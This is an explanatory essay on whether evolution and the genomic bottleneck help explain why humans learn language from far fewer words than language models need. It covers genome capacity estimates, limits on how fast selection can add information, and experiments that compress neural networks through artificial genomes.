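# Evolution and the genomic bottleneck as explanations of human data efficiency

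## Why might evolution count as part of human training?

People learn to speak, read and reason from far less language than developers feed to a large language model. Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, or data efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. One explanation is that the usual comparison undercounts human training, because natural selection shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts out as random numbers. On this view, some of the model's training makes up for an evolutionary history it never had. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed this idea in 2019, along with a difficulty he named the genomic bottleneck. The genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain, so whatever evolution passes on must be encoded as compact rules.

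### The size of the gap

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that makes nearly 12 million words a year and a little over 200 million by the age of eighteen. Patel compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a frontier model. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. He calls the difference "close to a million fold", which fits only the top of his range. Relative to 200 million words, the ratio is 50,000 at ten trillion tokens, 500,000 at a hundred trillion, and a million at 200 trillion.

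The human figure is uncertain too. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound of a million words a month on what a child hears, or about 200 million by age twenty, and allows up to 400 million for someone who also reads two or three books a week. Children in homes with little talk may hear a tenth as much, or around 30 million words by twenty without reading, yet they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. A footnote in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives 350 million words by college age, with the caveat that human and machine "tokens" are not really the same thing, because people meet words in a rich context and models get bare text. The gap remains large under all of these estimates, since even 400 million words is 25,000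 times smaller than ten trillion tokens.

Today's models would do worse if they were trained on only as much language as a young child hears. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models on about 2.8 million tokens of transcripts of what children in twenty English-speaking families heard and said at home. That is roughly what a child at Frank's lower bound hears in two and a half years. One of the models picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did no better than chance at picking the more plausible of two everyday scenarios, which was a test of basic world knowledge.

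### What a learner brings to the data

Pretraining uses most of the trillions of tokens. It is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict text. Before pretraining, the network has an architecture designed by engineers, but its connection strengths are random and it has no knowledge of any language.

How much data a learner needs depends on its prior, or inductive bias: whatever it brings to the data that makes it favour some solutions over others. Zador illustrates the point with a puzzle. What comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people would answer 10. But a polynomial of degree four has five adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all four numbers exactly and then put anything at all in fifth place, 42 for instance. A learner that considers only straight lines gets to 10 after seeing two numbers. Large networks resemble the polynomial.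 They have enough adjustable parameters to fit almost anything, and as a rule they need a great many examples to rule out the wrong fits. A good prior does some of that ruling out beforehand. (A bad one does harm: the straight-line learner will never master a curve.)

So if children need few examples, one place to look is their priors, and one place those could come from is evolution.

### Zador's argument

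*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) begins by arguing that children cannot be learning mainly from labelled examples. In supervised learning, the method behind most of the successes of that time, a network trains on pairs such as a picture and the word "giraffe". One system that answered questions about images had trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. Zador calculates that a child would have to ask a question every second of her first year to match it, which no child does. He takes a year to be about ten million seconds. The true number is nearer thirty million, but the difference does not affect the argument.

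The machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun favoured an obvious reply, that children learn mostly without labels, from raw sensory data. Zador grants that children receive a great deal of this data and that no known principle rules out an algorithm able to exploit it. The reply has become stronger since he wrote, because language models are now pretrained without human labels, using the next word of the text as the right answer. A shortage of labels therefore no longer separates children from machines, though children still learn language from far fewer words.

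Zador's argument against the reply is that many animals become competent very quickly. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months. Many animals function well after a million seconds of life (under twelve days), or even a hundred thousand (just over one day). That may be too little time for even the cleverest learning algorithm. If so, much of their competence must be innate, meaning that it depends on brain features the genome specifies without help from experience.

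Burrowing in *Peromyscus* mice is the most carefully tested of his examples. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises towards the surface but stops short of it. Its sister species, the deer mouse, digs one short tunnel. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and genetics of precocious burrowing behavior in Peromyscus mice*, swapped pups between parents of the two species, and the pups still dug their own species' burrows. Some oldfield mice began at 17 days old, ten days before any deer mouse. Practice does not explain the difference either. Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) report in *Behavioral genetics and genomics* that laboratory-born mice that have never touched soil or watched another mouse dig still produce the right burrow, with an entrance tunnel of about 20 centimetres for the oldfield mouse and 7 for the deer mouse.

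Showing that a behaviour is innate requires experiments of this sort. Hoekstra and Robinson also describe a large difference in aggression between island and mainland deer mice, but raising the offspring in a common laboratory showed that the difference had no heritable component.

Zador uses two imaginary species to explain why evolution would build in so much. Species X is born with 98% of its mature ability to survive and reproduce, while Species Y is born with 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both reach the same mature level, X has the advantage because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. The percentages are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the two species reaching the same level. Learning can be the better strategy when it leads to a higher level than instinct alone could reach, as it may when the surroundings change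 within a single lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the groves are.

A fully innate behaviour like burrowing has only an indirect bearing on data efficiency, because people have to learn skills such as speaking a language. Inherited structure that makes later learning faster matters more here, and Zador gives two examples. When rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that represents space, begin to respond to particular places. The tendency to form these "place cells" is innate, but the animal forms a new map in every new environment. The second example is face recognition. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but which faces an individual learns to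 recognize depends on its experience.

Zador then tentatively extends the pattern to language. He suggests that Wernicke's and Broca's areas, two regions of the cortex used for language, may provide a scaffold on which a child quickly learns a particular grammar and vocabulary. This step matters most for the comparison with language models, but it has the least evidence behind it. Zador cites two books and doesn't estimate how much learning the scaffold saves.

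### Two loops in animals, one in machines

Zador thinks part of the confusion comes from the word "learning". In machine learning it covers any process that extracts statistical regularities from data and stores them in a network's parameters, while in biology it covers only what an individual gains from its own experience. Evolution fits the machine learning definition quite well, because it extracts regularities from the world, though very slowly, with the number of offspring an individual leaves as the signal of success.

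Animals have two nested optimization processes. Evolution, the outer loop, works across generations and can change the brain's wiring only indirectly, through the genome. Learning, the inner loop, adjusts the connections themselves within one lifetime. An artificial network that starts from random connection strengths has one training process to do the work of both. Zador suggests it would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" to rename supervised learning "supervised evolution".

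He had image classifiers in mind, but the point carries over to pretraining. If pretraining stands in for evolution and early childhood together, then the fair comparison sets a person who is picking up a new skill against a model that has already finished pretraining. (Patel, who rejects the evolutionary explanation, replies that models need far more data than people even then.)

Evolution drew on the life experiences of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, as Zador describes it, which makes a few trillion tokens look modest. But that figure measures only how much experience selection acted on, not how many bits of it ended up in the genome or how many words of hearing and reading those bits spare a child. The number of bits could be small even though the amount of experience was enormous. Engineers who reuse a trained network on a new task typically start with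 all or most of its connection strengths, while animal parents pass on only a genome.

### What has dated since 2019

Zador also wrote in his paper that the artificial networks of the day could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. That judgment is now out of date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports a top score of 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador admitted he had been wrong about language. Until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model would be any good without grounding in the physical world.

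This does not affect the question of data, because the models acquired these abilities by training on trillions of words. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) accepts that current systems have language and reasoning but still finds a gap of five orders of magnitude between the ten trillion words used to train a model and the hundred million a person learns from. He estimates that a person would need about 240,000 years to read a language model's training text.

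### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that evolution was our pretraining may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that human word counts and model token counts can't be compared directly. A person's 200 million words leave out any structure present at birth, while a model gets nearly everything it will ever know about language from its trillions of tokens. Zador's argument is enough to establish this claim, and anyone who accepts the deer-mouse experiments should accept it.

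The strong claim is that inherited structure explains most of the gap, which is a factor of 50,000 or more. This is a quantitative claim about humans, but Zador's evidence comes mostly from other animals. When he made the case to Nautilus in *Why AI Needs a Genome*, his examples were fish, bees, flies and roaches. He calls humans "an outlier", a species that spends more time learning than perhaps any other. His own model of species X and Y suggests that a long, helpless childhood would evolve in a species that benefits unusually from learning, which makes animals like spiders a poor guide to humans.

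He does offer a reason to generalize. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and he sees no evidence that their brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Language and reason may therefore come fairly easily once the older mammalian equipment is in place. That is plausible, but it weakens the strong claim. The more recent language is, the less time selection had to build anything specific to it, so more of the saving in data must come from general-purpose structure that people share with mice, which do not learn to talk.

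There are other possible explanations for the same gap. Frank's 2023 article lists evolutionary history alongside the richness of children's sensory experience and the social, interactive way in which they receive language, and treats the three as compatible. His later work shows how hard they are to separate. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analyses parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children said between the ages of 8 and 36 months. Frank fitted a model whose exponent equals 1 if each word a child hears contributes equally to learning at every age. His estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, which means that older toddlers learn far more from the same amount of speech than younger ones. The exponent stayed near 1 for small language models that he trained on 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a child hears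 by age three.

So children become more efficient over time, rather than just keeping a fixed advantage from the start. Some of that improvement could come from the brain maturing on an inherited timetable, which would support the evolutionary explanation. Some could come from children using the words and grammar they already have to work out new ones, which is learning within a lifetime. Frank names both possibilities, but a statistical fit to parents' reports cannot show how much each contributes. The inherited contribution is limited, though, because all of it has to reach the child through a genome that holds, by Zador's estimate, no more than about a gigabyte.

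## How much can the genome carry, and what could fit in it?

Zador's figure of one gigabyte is a rounded upper limit. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four bases, which takes two bits to specify, so the sequence can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The most common figure, 750 megabytes, comes from rounding the genome to 3 billion letters. Both numbers describe the genome's total capacity, not how much information about the brain it contains.

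Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which is four times too high. That is the size of a text file that uses a whole byte for each letter. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so some people double the 775 megabytes, but the copies are nearly identical and the second adds little. These differences hardly affect the argument, because a full list of the brain's connections would be hundreds of thousands of times larger than any of these figures.

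### Listing every connection

Zador estimates the size of that list from round numbers. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes log2(10^11) bits, which is about 37. A list that names the target of every connection therefore needs 3.7×10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes. Divided by the genome's 6.2 billion bits, that gives a shortfall of about 600,000-fold. (Zador writes "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than his own numbers give.)

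Other calculations give similar results. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Zador's laboratory, counts only the cortex and finds a shortfall of five to six orders of magnitude. Alexei Koulakov, a co-author of that paper, puts the cortex at 280 terabytes and the shortfall at 400,000-fold in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. The list of connections leaves out their strengths, which would add a few bits for each connection, but it also overstates the information needed by allowing any neuron to connect to any other. If each neuron could choose only among 10,000 neighbours, the same method would need 13 bits per connection, and the genome would still be too small by a factor of more than 200,000.

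The roundworm *C. elegans* could in principle inherit a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system. It has 302 neurons, so a table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible pair has 302 × 302 entries, or about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough for more than two thousand copies of the table. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. A human can't inherit a complete wiring diagram, because the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons as the worm's, while the human genome is only about thirty times larger.

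But genome size is a poor guide to what an animal inherits. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, yet it isn't thought to have a richer set of instincts. Since evolution could have given us a bigger genome, he suggests that having a small one may be an advantage. The lungfish example also suggests that much of a genome may carry no useful information.

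### How much of the sequence matters

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is under natural selection today, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2%. They aligned the genomes of pairs of mammals and looked for long stretches without inserted or deleted letters. Such mutations accumulate at random where they are harmless, so an excess of long undisturbed stretches is a sign that selection has removed them. The ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue biochemical activity across the human genome, found some activity in about 80% of it. Using that figure would barely lower the ceiling, but activity is a looser test than selection because DNA can be active without doing anything for the organism.

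That is 253 million letters, or about 63 megabytes at two bits each. The estimate depends on extrapolating from comparisons between species to the present day and on assuming that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant. Still, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* used a different method to compare the human genome with those of 33 other mammals and arrived at about 7%.

Selection is the better test of what evolution passed on, because random mutation gradually erases any inherited instruction that selection doesn't maintain. The 63 megabytes is not a strict ceiling, however. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that DNA under selection probably holds less than two bits per letter, because several different sequences often do the same job. This lowers the figure. They also point out that selection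 too weak to detect at any one site could maintain a good deal of information spread over very many sites, which would raise it. Nobody has measured either effect for the whole genome.

Only part of this information concerns the brain. Much of it goes into building a working cell, which has to obtain energy, recycle waste and divide. People share much of that machinery with yeast. When Patel asked his guest, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, how many letters go towards wiring the brain, Marblestone did not have a number. If the share were a third, that would be about 20 megabytes. It may not be possible to separate the brain's share cleanly, because many genes work both in the brain and elsewhere.

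There is even less room for anything specific to human language. Human and chimpanzee DNA are usually estimated to differ in around 1 or 2% of their letters, and 2% is about 62 million letters. If the differences fell evenly across the genome, about 5 million of them would lie in DNA under selection, and roughly half of those would have arisen on the chimpanzee side of the family tree. Many of the remaining 2.5 million probably have no effect. The rest have to account for everything distinctively human, including the skeleton, the immune system and the skin, as well as any detailed inherited grammar.

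Counting letters is a crude way to compare designs, because different letters can encode the same design and a change to one letter can have a large effect. Rands and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the human genome has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lineages separated, yet they also cite human DNA switches that work correctly in the hearts of mouse embryos despite weak similarity in sequence. So although the chimpanzee comparison limits how much new detail evolution could have added for language, a small change might still have made a large difference to learning.

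### How fast selection can add information

A second way to estimate how much information the genome carries is to ask how quickly selection could have added it. The essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* starts from the fact that, in a stable population, a pair of parents leaves two surviving offspring on average. If they have sixteen, selection can at most keep the best two. That takes three halvings, each worth one bit, so selection adds at most three bits. For mammals, the essay estimates that the actual rate is roughly one bit per generation, shared among all the genetic variants under selection.

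Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a bound of this kind that he first published in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, a species gains at most about log2(N/2) bits of information per generation over the long run. Worden measures this information in the species' traits rather than in its DNA. For example, a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. Animals with brains have existed for about 500 million years, or some 100 million generations. Worden supposes, for illustration, that a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, which gives a total of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

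Worden then applies the limit to the last 2 million years, when the human brain grew quickly. That is 80,000 to 100,000 generations (his paper gives 10,000, apparently by mistake). At a tenth of a bit per generation, they add about a kilobyte. He concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that language must be built mainly from abilities that already existed.

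Worden's limit is open to dispute. The physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction allows far faster gains, up to about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome like ours. His model assumed that each letter adds its own small amount to fitness. Worden fairly objects that organisms don't work like that, since a whole chain of enzymes fails if one of them does. But this objection doesn't show that his own limit is right. Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that doesn't assume additive fitness, and it is higher than the early limits by a factor of about the population size.

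This is because the early limits treat evolution as deterministic. When selection is strong, much of it goes into spreading a variant through the population quickly, and that speed adds no information to the final genome. Weak selection only shifts the odds at each site, but it needs only small fitness differences per site and can act on thousands of sites at once. With a population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, the new bound would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and some of it was later reversed. So Worden's figure may be a reasonable guess at the typical rate, but it isn't a proven maximum. At the higher rate, the 2 million years of human brain growth could have added several megabytes.

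A fair working range for the inherited design of the brain is therefore one megabyte to a few tens of megabytes. If Zador's "quadrillions of individuals" means 10^15 animals, and each lived for just a million seconds, together they lived for 10^21 seconds. If that experience produced 10 million bits about the brain, each bit took about 3 million years of animal life. Even if all 63 megabytes concerned the brain, each bit would have taken about 60,000 years. The yield is so low because each life, however eventful, affects selection only through the number of offspring, while a language model in pretraining gets a correction at every token.

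### Weights and wiring rules

A large trained language model would not fit in the genome. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times the capacity of the genome and nearly 13,000 times that of the part under selection. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a small image classifier a thousand-fold, but the same compression would only reduce Llama 3 to about the size of the whole genome.

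The genome might, however, carry a compact recipe for building a network, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra took this possibility seriously in a well-known 2020 forecast. She tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, one of her six hypotheses was a "genome anchor", in which the model would use about as much processing power as a brain but have only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, around 750 million. The idea was that evolution had searched through small genomes rather than through all possible large brains, and that engineers might do the same. Cotra gave this hypothesis a weight of 10%, and it implied that training would take about 10^33 arithmetic operations.

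Cotra's overall forecast, a median date of about 2050, now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% she had assumed. The error therefore isn't evidence for or against the genome anchor, which is best read as part of the history of forecasting. The anchor's weak point was that it treated a byte of DNA as an adjustable parameter, although the two function quite differently.

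DNA works through development, so it can specify a large structure with a short rule. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Neurons carry molecular tags on their surfaces, which growing fibres use to find the right cells to connect to. Much of the cortex seems to repeat similar modules, so one description can cover many of them. A genome could also set what engineers call hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in a network or how quickly its connections change during learning.

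Simple rules like these explain repeated structure well, but, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, they don't typically produce a network that performs a complex and specific task, such as spinning a web. One of Zador's examples suggests a way around this: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. That instruction is a single sentence, but the resulting network may have millions of connections, because a learning process with a criterion for winning fills in the detail.

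### Inherited loss functions

Marblestone thinks evolution relied heavily on this trick. A loss function, or reward function, is the rule that defines error or success for a learner. Pretraining uses a very simple one, next-token prediction. In the interview with Patel, he suggests that the brain has many, which apply to different regions, switch on at different ages, and together act as a curriculum. He calls this a "personal hunch".

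He takes the mechanism from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts with a general architecture but little content. The steering subsystem, in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and crude senses of its own.

Fear of spiders shows how the two could work together. Suppose an innate circuit triggers a flinch when something small, dark and fast approaches the skin. A part of the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, then learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs are concepts the cortex has already formed, rather than raw images. If the concept "spider" is active before many flinches, the predictor learns to associate it with flinching. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to cause alarm, without the genome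 having to encode the word "spider" or even a good picture of one.

If this is right, it partly explains how such a small genome could help learning so much. Patel, who elsewhere treats the genome's size as an objection to the evolutionary account, points out that a reward function can be one line of code, and that a thousand such lines take up very little space. At 50 characters a line, they would take up 50 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the DNA under selection. This somewhat understates the space needed, because a line of code that rewards eye contact works only if another program can already recognize eyes. Marblestone accepts that the steering subsystem needs its own machinery for vision, hearing and touch, and expects much of the brain's share of the genome to encode that machinery.

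Marblestone's main evidence comes from catalogues of mouse brain cell types by Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and others. He reports that they found many more unusual cell types in the regions he assigns to steering than in the cortex. He would expect this if evolution had wired the steering regions in detail, since a neuron needs distinctive surface molecules to find a particular partner without learning. The cortex would need fewer types because it repeats one general design.

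The evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't establish it. As Marblestone says, a catalogue of cell types doesn't show how the cells connect or what they do. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many specialized cells whether or not any of them generate rewards for learning. Even a complete map of innate rewards wouldn't show how much data they save. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "very speculative", and no experiment he mentions compares learning with and without such rewards.

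### How a short rule can save a great deal of data

The saving can be calculated for an example from image recognition. A network layer might turn an image of 28 by 28 pixels into another grid of the same size, so that it has 784 inputs and 784 outputs. In a fully connected layer, every input has its own connection to every output, which makes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolutional layer with a 3×3 filter has only nine, because each output depends only on the matching pixel and its eight neighbours, and all the outputs use the same nine weights. Those two conditions make up the entire rule, which a programmer can write in a few lines.

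Now suppose the correct transformation is a 3×3 filter, such as one that picks out vertical edges, and the learner sees images paired with correct, noise-free outputs. In the fully connected layer, each output has 784 unknown weights and each image supplies one equation for them, so the learner needs 784 suitably varied images to solve for them. The convolutional layer has nine unknown weights in total, and a single image supplies 784 equations, so one typical image is enough.

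A rule of the same length also saves more data on larger problems. For images of 280 by 280 pixels, the fully connected layer needs 78,400 examples and the convolution still needs one. Genome capacity therefore limits how much detail an animal can inherit, but does not similarly limit how much data the inheritance saves.

The rule works only because it builds in a fact about the world, that an edge is still an edge when it moves across the visual field. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same fixed way, the fully connected layer would learn as well as before, while the convolution would fail however many examples it was trained on. Brains probably can't apply the rule exactly, since neurons have no known way to copy the strength of one connection to hundreds of others. They could inherit the local wiring but would have to reach similar strengths through development or experience.

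Zador regards convolution as the kind of constraint evolution would be expected to discover, and engineers based it partly on studies of the visual cortex. No one has identified a comparable rule for language in the human genome. Such a rule would easily fit in a few kilobytes, so we can't tell from the genome's size whether one exists.

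## What happens when a neural network is passed through a small genome?

Nobody can yet read the brain's wiring rules from human DNA, but researchers can build an artificial genome and measure how much useful structure fits into it. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the connection strengths of ordinary neural networks into a description hundreds or thousands of times smaller. They measured how well the resulting network performed before any training of its own, which they call innate performance, and how quickly it learned afterwards.

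### The algorithm

The method uses two networks. The p-network (p for phenotype) represents the brain and performs the task. The much smaller g-network represents the genome. Every neuron in the p-network has a label, a string of ones and zeros that stands in for the molecular tags on real neurons. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces the whole p-network. The g-network has too few parameters to store each connection separately, so it has to learn patterns that hold across many of them.

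For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the p-network has 784 inputs (one for each pixel in an image), a middle layer of 800 neurons and 10 outputs (one for each digit). That makes 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200 connections. Another 810 parameters, called biases, set how easily each neuron responds, bringing the total to 636,010 parameters.

Each label has ten bits, so a g-network needs 20 inputs to take in two labels. In the main version, these inputs feed layers of 30 and 10 units and then a single output, for a total of 951 parameters. Each of the two layers of connections has its own g-network of this kind. A third g-network, with 61 parameters, generates the biases of the middle layer, and the last ten biases are stored directly. The artificial genome therefore has 951 + 951 + 61 + 10 = 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression of the full network's 636,010.

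The goal is to find a genome G that minimizes

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where E₀ is the error of the p-network before it has any training, H is the amount of information in the genome, and λ sets how heavily size counts against it. In practice Shuvaev and colleagues used the number of parameters as a stand-in for H, fixed it in advance, and minimized the error for that size.

Training alternates between the two networks. The p-network starts with random connection strengths and trains on 10,000 images. The g-network then trains to reproduce the resulting strengths, and its imperfect copy becomes the p-network's starting point for the next round. Over 500 rounds, this process produces a p-network that does the task well and is simple enough for the g-network to reproduce.

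### Performance at birth

The table gives innate performance on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and airplanes. All scores are for images the networks had not trained on, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Compression | Innate accuracy | Accuracy of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
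| MNIST | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Innate accuracy depends on the pattern of connections as well as the range of strengths. When the researchers shuffled the generated MNIST strengths among the connections, accuracy fell to chance.

The method also worked for networks that learn by trial and error. On the Atari game BeamRider, a p-network with 3.3 million parameters played its first game almost as well as a trained network, after about 3,500-fold compression. Results on Space Invaders were similar. In HalfCheetah, where a network controls the joints of a simulated running animal, the animal ran well on its first attempt after 4.9-fold compression. That network had only 6,092 parameters, so there was much less to compress.

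### A better start or faster learning

These results show that a small genome can encode a skill. The more important result for data efficiency is that the CIFAR-10 networks, which began training at up to 76% accuracy, improved no faster from there than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted the learning curves sideways to line up the starting points, the curves coincided. They had not expected this, and they describe the compressed network as "hot-started".

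A better start and faster learning save data in different ways. Suppose an ordinary learner reaches accuracy f(n) after n examples. A learner with a head start worth h examples reaches f(n + h), so it saves h examples however long it trains. A learner that gets k times as much out of each example reaches f(kn), so it needs 1/k as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

A head start can't plausibly explain the human advantage in language. Suppose a model needs ten trillion tokens to reach an adult's level and a person needs 200 million words. If both followed the same learning curve, the person's head start would have to be worth 99.998% of the model's training. A newborn would then be almost as capable as the finished model. But newborns know no language, and the genome can't specify which one they will grow up with. To explain the advantage, inherited structure would have to make children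 learn far more from each word.

The head start on CIFAR-10 didn't save data overall either, because the outer loop had trained on the same task. Its 500 rounds each included ten passes through the training images, for a total of 5,000 passes. For MNIST, 500 rounds of 10,000 images come to 5 million image presentations, about four times the 1.2 million that an ordinary network needed to reach 98%. The procedure moved the training to an earlier stage and made it longer, though this may still benefit an animal that has to function soon after birth.

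A fairer test of inherited learning ability uses one task for the outer loop and another for the lifetime. When the outer loop used MNIST and the lifetime task was Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, the p-network learned slightly more slowly than one with random connections. The artificial genome helped a good deal when the outer loop used CIFAR-10 and the lifetime task was to recognize house numbers in photographs. An ordinary network needed about 20 epochs, or passes through the training images, to learn the house numbers. A network that started with all the connections from a trained CIFAR-10 network needed about one epoch, and a compressed copy with 92 times fewer parameters did equally well.

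Compression even improved the transfer when the researchers passed on only the first of the nine layers and left the rest random. The network with the compressed layer reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for a network with an exact copy. When they passed on only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than one trained from scratch. The early layers seem to hold features useful for many kinds of image, while the last ones are specific to the original categories. But these figures measure training time more than data, since a network sees every training image in its first epoch.

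HalfCheetah gave a similar result. Uncompressed networks often earned their reward by odd methods, such as tumbling or sliding along upside down, while compressed ones ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed ones took much longer. The researchers attribute this to compression acting as a regularizer, a constraint that favours simpler solutions. In their view, the simple gait carried over to higher gravity better than the odd methods did.

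### How far the model is from biology

The brain would need far more compression than any of these networks. The shortfall from the previous section was about 600,000-fold, some 170 times the best compression ratio on BeamRider. Larger networks may be easier to compress, because the labels needed to tell neurons apart grow slowly with network size. Ten bits can distinguish 1,000 neurons, and 37 bits can distinguish 100 billion. But a genome large enough to label every neuron could still be too small to describe a working brain.

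Improving the genome is also much easier for the artificial outer loop than for evolution. The loop uses gradient descent, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, whereas selection involves no such calculation. The loop also copies what the p-network learned back into the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents learned, and therefore biologically unrealistic. They argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution, because selection can gradually build in a behaviour that individuals at first had to learn. But the artificial loop gets far more feedback than selection does. In each MNIST round, the g-networks trained on the values of about 120,000 individual parameters.

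Later work has extended the method but has not shown that it reduces the amount of data a network needs. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues grouped neurons into cell types. Their genome stores only the average and spread of the connection strengths between each pair of types, and every individual draws its own values at random. This gave better innate performance than the original method at high compression but worse at low compression.

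In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a g-network to connect the modules of a network that had to remember up to 40 recent bits. They report greater "learning efficiency", which they define as the difficulty of the task solved per trainable parameter. Their networks had fewer parameters to train, but that doesn't mean they needed fewer examples.

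In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks that had gone through simulated evolution showed no advantage in baseline performance but learned about ten times faster. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result and closer to what human data efficiency requires. However, evolution and learning adjusted the same connection strengths in this model, so what the networks inherited didn't have to be compressed into a smaller genome.

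### Installing a prior for language

Other researchers have tested how much a general prior helps with language without using a bottleneck. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, began with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They generated thousands of these languages, with simple rules more common than complicated ones. In each of 25,000 episodes, a copy of the network trained on a few strings from one language and was then tested on new strings from it. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting connection strengths so that the next copy would learn better.

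The resulting network learned 56 test languages almost as efficiently as a Bayesian program with a built-in preference for simple rules. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as that program. The first network still had to work out each language from examples, so its advantage over the standard network was a gain in learning speed.

The gain almost disappeared on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of network on 8.6 million words that parents had said to children and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The network with the prior scored 19.66 and the standard one 19.75. In the preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023), the scores on half the corpus were 22.7 with the prior and 23.4 without it, and for a small network on 1/32 of the corpus they were 51.2 and 57.4.

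Those scores allow a rough estimate of how much data the prior saved. If perplexity falls as a power of the amount of text, the standard network's improvement between half the corpus and all of it shows how much extra text would produce a given drop in perplexity. By this estimate, the prior helped as much as about 13% more text at half the corpus and 2% more at the full size. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a prior has little effect when the training set is large, and that their formal languages, with at most ten symbols each, are very unlike English. They also found that the method worked less well for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, than for the older type they used.

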